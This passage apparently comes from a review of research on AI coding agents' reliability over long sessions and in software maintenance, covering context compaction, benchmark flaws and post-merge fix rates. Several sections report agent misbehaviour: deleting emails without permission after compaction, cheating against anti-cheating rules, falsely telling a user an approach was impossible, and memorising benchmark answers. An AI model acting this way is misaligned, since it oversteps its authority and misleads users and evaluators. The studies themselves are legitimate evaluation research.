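Opus 4.5's context window was too small for the largest setting, but Gemini 3 Flash's performance also declined, even though its window was four times as large as the data. As the data grew beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls agents made barely increased, although there was more to find.

Some of this effect may come from the extra work that more data creates, though Zeng and colleagues attribute all of it to length. In one task, the agent collects the dates of final exams from a course website and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet, and the whole spreadsheet has to be correct. An agent that gets each exam right 99% of the time, however long the list is, would complete a list of 10 exams correctly in about 90% of cases and a list of 100 in about 37%.

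Irrelevant text by itself may do little harm. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) added neutral filler to a search task, and small models still found the answer 96% to 99% of the time at 32,000 tokens. The paper proposes that the harm comes from text that competes with the answer. A long coding session has plenty of such text. After three edits to the invoicing tool's tax function, the transcript may contain four versions of it, only one of them current.

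### Longer sessions and more requirements

Spreading a request over several messages can cause problems even in a short session. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and revealed at most one piece per message. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became slightly less capable and much less reliable with as few as two pieces. Two messages come nowhere near filling a context window, so the more likely cause is that the models had to start or revise their answers without the full requirements.

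Errors also accumulate over long editing sessions. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) had models repeatedly edit documents from 52 fields, including code. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The damage was worse with larger documents, longer sessions and distracting files. Most of the documents weren't programs, and a program with that much corruption would often stop working or fail a test.

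Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramDistill*, tried to separate the length of a session from the number of things an agent has to get right. They removed features from web applications and asked agents to restore them, using a working copy of the application as a guide. In the harder tasks, up to eight of the missing features depended on one another. GPT-6 Astra restored everything in 100% of the tasks with one missing feature and 64% of those with eight. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell from 96% to 32%.

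Tasks with more missing features also produced longer sessions, so the researchers grouped the attempts by the average amount of text the model received at each step. The table shows the success rate averaged over nine models.

| Average tokens per step | 1 missing feature | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 | 82.6% | 77.1% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 | 77.0% | 58.9% | 39.5% | 30.1% | 22.5% |
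| 120,000–200,000 | 54.5% | 68.8% | 33.3% | 25.4% | 23.1% |

Success fell steeply as the number of features grew, even when the amount of text was similar. Success also tended to be lower when there was more text, but this may be because hard tasks take longer. When Kim and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, those with more text did slightly better (a correlation of +0.11). These results are the best evidence from recent models working on code that the number of connected requirements matters more than the length of the session.

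Some decline would occur even if features were no harder to restore together than alone. Opus 5 restored a single missing feature in 96% of tasks, and at that rate per feature it would restore all eight in 72% of tasks. It actually did so in 32%, which suggests that connected features are harder to restore together. The 96% is imprecise, however, because only 50 of the 300 tasks had a single missing feature.

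### What compaction loses

Compaction usually starts when a session has filled 90% to 95% of the context window. Some harnesses first try to save space in other ways. OpenCode, for example, removes old command output before generating a summary, according to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026).

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out two basic limits of compacting a session into a summary. The model writes the summary before the next request arrives, so it has to predict which details will matter. Each later summary builds on the previous one, so repeated compaction can only lose more of the original session.

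The user of the invoicing tool might say at the start, "Never change the order of the CSV columns, because our accountant's software depends on it." The export code contains the current order but not the rule. If the summary leaves out the rule, the agent can't learn from the program that it must not move a column.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13.

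Across a larger set of tests, compaction preserved an average of 17% of such instructions, ranging from almost none when the method kept only the five most recent turns to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini in its best setting. The team also took 126 constraints from real GitHub issues and summarised the coding sessions in which agents had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. In one set of sessions, retention was about 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as the sessions grew to 100,000.

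Losses were smaller in a study of real conversations between developers and agents. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 Claude Code sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of the user's 269 instructions. What the user had asked for made a large difference:

| Type of instruction | Share lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
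| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Wang and colleagues took many of their summaries from small models and tested only constraints on how to do a task, the kinds that Salle and colleagues found most at risk. The two results are therefore compatible, and Salle and colleagues' result is closer to what a developer using a current agent would see.

The losses grow as a session goes on. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, although the harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. These omissions do not explain why agents cheated, since the cheating began before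 the first compaction.

Compaction had much less effect on whether agents completed their tasks. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both with windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse with early compaction on one of the three benchmarks, scoring 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 or more. Salle and colleagues suggest that most of the damage doesn't show up in benchmarks because the goal never changes and the agent can reread its own files. In a real project, the user keeps adding instructions, and many of them exist only in the conversation.

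A summary can also lose a decision that the agent has made but not yet carried out. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a session in which a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, found a way to do exactly what the user wanted, but its context was compacted before it had written any code. It then built a workaround and told the user that the original approach was impossible.

The researchers restarted the session many times from just before that point. Without compaction, the agent stuck to its plan in all 15 runs. With the harness's standard summary, it often didn't. A method that kept all of the agent's visible messages word for word made it stick to the plan about twice as often as the standard summary did. The agent had stated the decision only in its private reasoning, which the standard summariser doesn't see. This is a single case, and Woolford and Suzuki designed the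 better method themselves, but the method had the same advantage with a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Correct code that the agent overwrites

Agents can also lose track of a solution while the whole session is still in the context window. In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 recorded runs by seven models, including GPT-5, on single issues. With two of the three harnesses, 60% to 69% of the stronger models' failures came after the agent had found and edited the right functions.

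The researchers sorted 914 failures of this kind from SWE-bench Verified. In 39.7% of them, the agent had worked on the right code and then abandoned or damaged its own progress, which they call coherence collapse. It took two forms:

- In 29.1% of the failures, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final patch.
- In 10.6%, the agent wrote something close to the developers' fix and later overwrote or broke it.

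In five cases, the agent's code was at one point identical to the developers' fix. All five intermediate versions passed the full test suite, so the agent would have succeeded if it had stopped there.

Coherence collapse accounted for 21.7% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% in the longest. But nearly all of the increase came from repeated editing, which makes a run longer, so the length may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. Spoiling a nearly correct fix was equally common in short and long runs (a correlation of 0.001). The models tested are now old, and their rates may not apply to current agents.

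### Which failures need a large context

Of the failures described so far, only those caused by compaction or by cutting off text that doesn't fit require a large context. Some harnesses let users or developers choose when to compact, so compaction can happen at a low token count. Keeping the program small doesn't rule out these failures, because a session working on a 17,000-token program can still grow to 200,000 tokens.

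Agents also pass on broken code, leave fixes half finished and overwrite correct fixes in sessions that fit easily into the context window, so a larger window wouldn't prevent these failures. Agents miss details at every context length, but the older tests on code suggest that this becomes more common as the model takes in more text. None of those tests used the newest models.

A developer working on a small program can avoid most compaction by starting a new session for each request, since the agent can reread all the code. But sessions after the first won't include the rule about the accountant's columns unless it is in a file that the agent reads at the start of every session.

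## What benchmarks of single changes leave out

By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had solved 97% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It is tempting to conclude that a model with this score can maintain a codebase. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The tests accept correct patches and reject wrong ones.
- The request contains everything the agent needs to know.
- The starting code works, apart from the reported fault.
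- Nobody else edits the code while the agent is working.
- A project would accept any patch that passes the tests.

The assumption about the starting code stops holding once agents build on their own work, because they often start from code that already fails a test. The other assumptions also have problems, even for a single change.

### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500 that seemed fair. In February 2026, it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

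In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need. For example, the tests for an issue in Pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the issue didn't describe. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the benchmark task describes only one and tests all three.

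OpenAI also found that some of the answers had been in the models' training data. Given a fragment of one issue, GPT-5.2 named the function the developers had changed and reproduced the condition they had added. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce details of some fixes.

The flawed tasks make very high scores hard to interpret. If 59.4% of the 138 tasks are flawed, that is 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated 5% to 10%, and its page on the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed". An agent that failed all 82 could score at most 84%. Opus 5 scored 97%, so it failed only 15 tasks and must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have guessed the missing details or remembered them, or some of the tasks may be fairer than OpenAI thought. In any of these cases, the last few points are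 not good evidence of skill at maintenance.

The audit covered tasks that a model had often failed, so it was much more likely to find tests that are too strict than too lax. Lax tests are also common, since the tests for most SWE-bench Verified tasks accept at least one altered version of the developers' fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. Before the audit, the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

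### Whether maintainers would accept the patches

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review patches to those projects. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. The four reviewed 296 patches by AI models for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues and 47 of the original patches by human developers, without being told which were which.

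The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. This adjustment narrowed the average gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate from 35 percentage points to 24. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

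Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others passed the tests but broke other code or didn't properly fix the issue.

The comparison favours the agents in one way, because METR told the maintainers not to reject a patch for lacking tests. But each agent had only one attempt and got no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise a patch after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates for current models may differ.

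METR's results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. If unfair tests are common, the maintainers should probably have found more valid patches. But the sample is small, and a patch can be wrong even when the test that rejects it is unfair.

### Design rules that the request doesn't mention

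A project's rules are often found only in old discussions between its developers. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, used a language model to extract such rules, called design constraints, from code reviews, and people checked which ones applied to each issue. The benchmark, SWE-Shield, has 1,787 constraints for 495 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Three language models vote on whether a patch satisfies each constraint, violates it or isn't affected by it. Human experts agreed with the vote in 80.8% of sampled cases.

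One constraint requires a file-locking function in Django to catch only `BlockingIOError`. An agent's patch caught `OSError`, a much broader category of errors, so it could hide unrelated failures.

On the SWE-bench Verified tasks, three combinations of agent and model passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied all the constraints that applied. The second range understates compliance because it counts patches to which no constraint applied as failures. Without those patches, the range is 43% to 54%. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to satisfying the constraints. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was at most 0.12.

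Some violations are faults that the tests miss. Django's developers once fixed a problem with duplicate database results by adding a call to `distinct()`. The fix passed the tests, but they later removed it because it didn't work properly with the PostgreSQL database. The issue stayed open for nearly ten years. When Yu and colleagues gave the same issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent also used `distinct()` and passed every SWE-bench test.

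Telling agents the constraints helped only a little. After the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the relevant constraints and asked it to revise its patches, the share of patches that violated at least one fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. Most of the models also passed fewer tests after revising. The developers' own patches didn't always meet the constraints either, so a violation rate of zero would be too strict a standard.

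### Grading with the maintainers' own criteria

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has a benchmark whose scoring considers whether maintainers would accept a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion it must meet before a maintainer would merge it. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. The criteria can cover behaviour, style and whether the patch changes more than it needs to. Some tasks also run the agent's new tests on the original code, where they should fail.

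In one task, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning in a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The result looks correct today, so a test of current behaviour can't detect this small case of code debt. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning will go there.

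Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Its prompts leave more for the agent to work out, such as whether a reported bug also exists in similar code elsewhere. At launch in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. All three had scored between 44% and 55% on version 1.1, so the stricter standard separates the models much more. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

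Maintainers would not necessarily reject 50.9% of Fable 5.2's patches. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so at least 49.1% of the patches cleared them all, and probably more. The standard may also be stricter than an ordinary project's. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers found edge cases that the merged code had missed.

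Cognition has kept the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* rates the earlier version "Not enough info".

### Faults that nobody has reported

Every SWE-bench task starts with an issue, so somebody has already noticed the problem and described it. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find faults by themselves. For each of 100 open-source projects, the researchers chose a past version with as many known bugs as possible, 4,068 across all the projects. The agent was given the code, told to find and fix all the bugs, and allowed up to 12 hours. The study included only bugs that a careful reader could recognise from the repository, for example because the code contradicts its documentation.

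GPT-5.6 Sol did best, fixing 4.7% of the bugs. Claude Opus 5 fixed 1.3%. On 20 of the projects, the researchers also gave two models more information:

| Information given to the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| Names of the files to fix | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Lines to fix | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Issue reports | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue reports and lines | 78.1% | 43.8% |
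| Issue reports and lines, one bug per run | 87.3% | 82.9% |

The agents could fix most of the bugs once somebody had described them. Knowing where to look helped much less than knowing what was wrong. The last two rows also show that handling one bug at a time helped a lot, especially for Luna, the smaller model.

The scoring is harsh because a single regression in the existing tests cancels the credit for every repair in that project. But this can't be the main reason for the low scores, since the same rule applied when the agents had the issue reports. Agents also get no credit for fixing real bugs that nobody has reported.

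The 4.7% shows that an agent's score on reported issues is a poor guide to how many unreported ones it would find. It doesn't show that agents are worse than people at finding bugs, because people hadn't found these quickly either. The faulty lines had typically been unchanged for 481 days, and the developers' fix came another 293 days later. Smaller programs were easier, but Sol still fixed only 13.4% of the bugs in projects with fewer than 100,000 lines.

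Lieret and colleagues chose unusually buggy versions, so the average of 41 known bugs per project isn't typical. But it shows that even code written by people can pass its tests and still have many bugs.

### A user who edits the same code

In SWE-bench, only the agent changes the repository while it works, but real users often make changes at the same time. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found user edits in 59.0% of the real coding sessions in a published collection.

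The researchers used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to test how agents respond to conflicting edits. For each task, a separate agent wrote a small, plausible edit, averaging seven lines, that conflicted with the correct solution. The researchers checked that the developers' fix would fail when applied on top of the edit. When the tested agent reached that part of the code, the harness inserted the edit and sent a message attributing it to the user. It could do this up to three times per task.

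The edits lowered the success rates of nine models by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The strongest models lost little, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, but Qwen3-Coder fell from 57.2% to 40.7%. The interruption itself seems to do no harm, because edits that didn't conflict with the task changed the average success rate by 0.1 points across seven of the models.

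On 25 longer tasks, Opus 4.8 lost 10 percentage points and GPT-5.5 lost 8. Each model attempted each task twice, so these losses amount to only five of 50 attempts for Opus 4.8 and four of 50 for GPT-5.5.

Tan and colleagues also looked at tasks that an agent had solved alone but failed after an edit. In 63.3% of these failures, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. In 13.9%, the agent replaced it with something that was also wrong.

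A real user who puts the same code back three times probably wants it there, so a sensible agent might keep it or ask. The benchmark counts either response as a failure unless the final code passes the tests, so it tests whether agents notice and correct a user's error. The result for harmless edits is a better guide to ordinary collaboration.

### The limits of sequence benchmarks

Sequence benchmarks deal with only one of these problems, the assumption that the starting code is sound. They also have their own limits, some of which raise scores while others lower them.

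Short sequences make agents look better than they would over the life of a project. SWE-Maintain has three changes per sequence, and even Cuadron and Gupta's chains stop at 20 requests. Claude Opus 5.5 finished 66.7% of those chains with every test passing. If it had the same success rate over each further 20 requests, only 13% of projects would be working after 100. The figure could be higher if successes cluster in some projects.

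Hiding the tests of earlier requests lowers scores, because the agent can't run them as it usually could in a real project. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, hiding them lowered scores by four or five points.

Tests that depend on the developers' choice of names also lower scores. They lower scores more in a sequence of changes than in SWE-bench, because a function whose name differs from the developers' keeps failing its test after every later change. Benchmarks that test only a program's outputs, such as EvoCode-Bench and SlopCodeBench, largely avoid this problem.

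Strict tests can also distort comparisons of agent code and human code. CodeThread's largest losses came from SWE-bench Pro, where OpenAI found many tests that enforce unstated details. Functions rebuilt by an agent may lack details that the developers' code already contained, so the tests could account for some of the apparent harm from building on agent code.

SWE-CI, SWE-Maintain and ChainSWE all use public projects, as SWE-bench does, so models may have seen the projects' histories during training, which would raise scores. OpenAI's evidence comes from single changes. In a sequence, a remembered fix may work on the developers' code but not on the agent's, once the agent's earlier changes have made the two differ. Memorization would then also exaggerate the disadvantage of building on the agent's own code instead of the developers'.

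Most of the benchmarks use only Python, and it isn't clear whether this raises or lowers the scores. Models have probably seen more Python than most other languages, which would help them. But compilers for languages such as Java and Rust check the whole program before it runs, which Python doesn't do. A compiler would have reported the undefined `xrange` in `parse_crontab` immediately, so an agent might leave fewer faults of that kind in a compiled language.

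Finally, nobody reviews the code between changes in the benchmarks, so agents score lower than they would in a project with careful reviewers. Some of the patches METR's maintainers rejected had faults the tests had missed, and in such a project the agent would have had to fix them before the next request. The lack of review is realistic, however, for a user who accepts whatever the agent submits.

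## Follow-up fixes and rework in real projects

The benchmarks leave out much of what happens to a change in a working project. A maintainer may review the patch, automated tests may check it, and users complain if it breaks something. These checks might catch most of the failures that appear in experiments, or agents' changes might still need more repairs than people's. Records of merged pull requests can help settle this, but a simple comparison of agents with people can easily give the wrong answer.

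### Why raw comparisons mislead

Agents and people often get different work. Suppose 2% of simple changes and 8% of difficult ones later need a fix, whoever makes them. If 90% of the agents' changes are simple but only half of the people's are, 2.6% of the agents' changes would need a fix, compared with 5% of the people's. The agents would look almost twice as reliable, even though they do no better than people on changes of the same difficulty.

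Reviewers also filter the results. *Merged, Not Measured* reports that 41% of agents' pull requests, almost all by Devin, were merged across five repositories, compared with 80% of people's. Among approved pull requests, the rates were nearly the same (95% and 96%). The gap came largely from people merging their own work. In Airbyte, a data-transfer tool, people merged 152 of their 162 pull requests, although someone else had approved only 17. Of the agents' 169 pull requests, 72 were approved and 71 were merged.

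About nine in ten of the merged agent changes in Airbyte had therefore passed an independent review, compared with about one in ten of the merged human changes, so comparing what happened to the changes after merging would favour the agents. Agents' changes get much less review in other projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

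Finally, projects that adopt agents may differ from those that don't, and software development changes over time in both. Researchers often account for this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted agents with the change in a group that didn't. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents came into use. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have made a general trend look like an effect of the agents.

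Awan found no sign that developers put in less effort once they worked with agents. Pull request descriptions were 76.8% longer, and testing improved slightly. These findings are mildly reassuring about developers' habits, but they don't measure whether the programs worked.

### Fixes within 30 days

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured what happened after pull requests by coding agents were merged. They studied 6,774 pull requests by five agents, including Codex, Devin and Claude Code, from 891 repositories with at least 500 stars. They compared these with 5,044 merged, human-written pull requests from popular repositories in the same dataset.

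For each merged change, the researchers looked for a later pull request that was classified as a fix in the dataset, was merged into the same project within 30 days, and edited at least one of the same files. They ignored files that almost every change touches, such as changelogs. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the later change corrected the earlier one or merely touched the same file. A researcher checked 60 of the pairs that the model had labelled as direct fixes and found that 54 were correct. Accuracy was the same for agents' changes as for people's.

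The main comparison uses a sample much smaller than 6,774 because it includes only changes from the same months that have a full 30 days of history after them.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests compared | 2,012 | 4,063 |
| Followed by any fix to the same file | 20.9% | 14.7% |
| Followed by a direct fix of the change | 3.68% | 2.34% |

Within the same repositories, the odds of a direct fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). Without adjusting for repository, the figures in the table give an odds ratio of 1.59, so differences between projects don't seem to explain the gap. The interval is wide, however, and the data are compatible with odds only 10% higher for agents' changes.

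Agents' work needed 13 more fixes per 1,000 merged changes than people's. That difference is small for a single change but adds up over a sequence. If each change carried the same independent risk, the chance that at least one of 20 merged changes would need a direct fix within 30 days would be 53% for agents and 38% for people.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did not match the changes by difficulty or type of task, so some of the gap may reflect the tasks agents were given. Working habits could also contribute. A developer who notices a mistake in recent work can often push a correction straight to the main version, which the study wouldn't count, while an agent usually opens another pull request. But the study counted work as human when a person used an agent without leaving a trace, which would make the gap look smaller.

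The fix rates also aren't fault rates, because a fault counts only if somebody finds it and repairs it within 30 days in one of the same files. If the invoicing tool's screen and CSV export disagree after the rounding change, the study would miss the fault, because the repair goes into the export's file, which the rounding change never touched. It would also miss behavioural drift that causes trouble three months later. Its results mostly cover mistakes that somebody notices quickly, and half of the fixes within 30 days came in the first week.

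The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so they say little about agents running on late-2026 models.

### Who makes the fixes

Agents opened most of the pull requests that fixed their own changes. Of 263 direct fixes to agents' changes, 69.6% came from the same agent, 27.4% from a person and 3.0% from a different agent. People opened 89.1% of the fixes to human changes. Excluding Codex, which doesn't sign its commits, agents wrote every commit in 76.4% of the fixes they opened.

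This seems to conflict with the experiments in which agents rarely repaired failures from earlier changes, but nobody in those experiments told the agent that anything was wrong. In a real project, a user may report the fault, or a maintainer may notice it and ask the agent to repair it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues recorded who opened each fix, not who discovered the problem, so their result is compatible with *SWE-sweep*'s finding that agents can repair most faults once somebody has pointed them out.

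Agent changes with more commits before the merge were more likely to need a fix. Among changes in the same repository that touched a similar number of files, a change with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of a direct fix. A tenfold difference is unusual, since a typical pull request had only one to four commits. By the same estimate, doubling the number of commits would raise the odds by a factor of about 1.7. A high number of commits may simply reflect a difficult task, but it is still a reason to check the result more carefully.

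### How long introduced problems last

Faults that nobody fixes within a month may stay much longer. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, analysed 302,579 commits that carried visible marks of an AI tool, such as Copilot, Claude or Cursor, in 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. They ran static analysis, which checks code for known problem patterns without executing it, on the files before and after each commit. They then checked whether each new problem was still in the latest version of the project.

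About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 22.7% of the tracked problems were still there. The share was nearly the same for problems less than three months old (21.3%) as for those more than nine months old (22.8%). If developers removed problems at a steady rate, far fewer of the old ones would remain. This suggests that most problems that disappear do so early and that the rest tend to stay, although the older and newer commits also come from different mixes of projects and tools.

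Some problems may have disappeared because somebody deleted or rewrote the code for another reason, rather than to repair them. The measurements are also noisy. In a manual check of 99 reported problems, about one in seven were not real, and the program that tracked whether problems remained was right in about 85% of cases.

Most of the problems were minor, with code smells (signs of poor maintainability, such as unused variables) making up 89.3% of the total. AI-marked commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 compared with 432,748). But they added more security problems than they removed (about 1.5 times as many), and also more errors that could make the program fail.

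Errors of the last kind came from only 1,650 commits, about one in 180. About 82% of these errors were undefined names, like the missing `xrange` in parse_crontab. In Intel's librealsense, a library for depth cameras, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined. The program crashed when it reached that line, and a maintainer added the definition three weeks later. In the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, Devin passed a variable called `cache` that didn't exist, and the error was fixed 42 days later.

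Liu and colleagues had no comparison group of human commits, so their study can't establish that problems in AI-written code last longer than those in human-written code. Static analysis also can't detect most of the failures that matter in a sequence of changes, such as a wrong rounding rule or an export that doesn't match the screen.

Another study, by Rahman and Shihab, found that people change agents' code less often than human code, according to Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. The changes to agents' code were more often corrections and less often made to meet new needs. Code that people rarely change might be sound, or it might be code that nobody uses or wants to edit.

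The drawbacks of adopting a tool may also outlast its benefits. In a difference-in-differences study, He and others compared about 800 GitHub projects before and after they adopted the AI code editor Cursor. According to Liu and colleagues, the projects' development speed rose only temporarily, while the increase in code complexity persisted.

### Developers who take over AI-assisted code

A randomised trial can avoid many of the problems with project records. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes one with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a recipe website written in Java, 39 of them with an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 other people each extended one of these solutions without AI help. The researchers chose at random whether each second-phase participant received code written with or without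 an assistant.

The median time for the second task was 136 minutes with AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with code written without AI. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56), and its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. Borg and colleagues also found no significant difference in the CodeHealth of the finished code or in how productive the participants felt.

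One result does resemble the growth of complex functions in SlopCodeBench. Of the people who extended AI-assisted code, 55% made the program's complex methods worse, compared with 31% of those who extended the other code. But the first group also removed complex methods more often (20% compared with 9%). The researchers set a very low threshold for a complex method, a cyclomatic complexity of 4, so these figures are weak evidence about functions with dozens of branches.

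The trial supports SWE-Maintain's finding that AI-written code, when it works, is about as easy to extend as human-written code. Other developers received only first-phase solutions that had passed the acceptance tests, so the trial did not test how people cope with code known to be broken.

The study was also too small to detect a modest effect. With 75 participants, the researchers had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. They had assigned 225 people to the second task, but two-thirds never submitted a valid solution. If difficult code made some of them give up, the results would not show it. The first phase wasn't randomised. People chose whether to work with an assistant, so differences in the code may partly reflect differences between the people who wrote it.

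The trial took place in late 2024, and no participant handed the whole first task to an autonomous agent. The trial therefore tested code that people had written with AI help, which they probably understood better than code they had only asked an agent to write.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Somebody has to judge the agent's next patch, so it matters for maintenance whether people understand code they didn't write. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested this with 54 computer science students, who had 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an old model by late 2026.

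The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and spent up to 20 minutes adding features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The students who had used the agent had completed the first task faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a difference researchers usually call large.

On the second task, the agent's users did only slightly better than the others, although they had started with more complete programs. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well each program had worked at the start, the agent's users did worse. The researchers conclude that the better starting code and the weaker understanding roughly cancelled out. That is plausible, but the adjustment compares students who are no longer randomly matched, because a student who got a poor result with an agent may differ from one who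 got the same result alone.

The questions may also make the practical loss look larger than it is. Half of them tested recall, such as which functions existed in the program, and the students couldn't look at the full code as a maintainer could. Students who used the agent were not clearly worse at predicting the effect of changing a given piece of code, which is the kind of question closest to maintenance.

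Students who pasted the task description into the agent's prompt or accepted its edits automatically understood less. Students with more background knowledge understood more, but with the agent they produced no better programs than beginners did. A working program is therefore weak evidence that the person who requested it could review the next change.

Developers report similar difficulties in InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), where the main bottleneck has moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. The survey's sponsor, Undo, sells tools for finding the causes of faults, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

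### More code and more review

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that AI tools led companies to produce more code without a matching rise in finished work. This pattern would be expected if agents' changes need extra work before anyone can use them. The study used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, and estimated the effects using differences in when firms adopted the tools.

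After firms adopted coding agents, developers added 30% more lines of code and opened 23% more pull requests. The number of tasks completed in Jira, a work-tracking program, did not rise significantly, and Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no sign that the tasks had become larger.

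Code review appears to be the bottleneck. Reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is the most direct evidence that agents cause rework in companies, but the rework happens before the merge. Reviewers may be stopping faults that would otherwise reach users. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, wrote of an earlier version of the study that code quality didn't seem to be suffering, which is compatible with more work in review.

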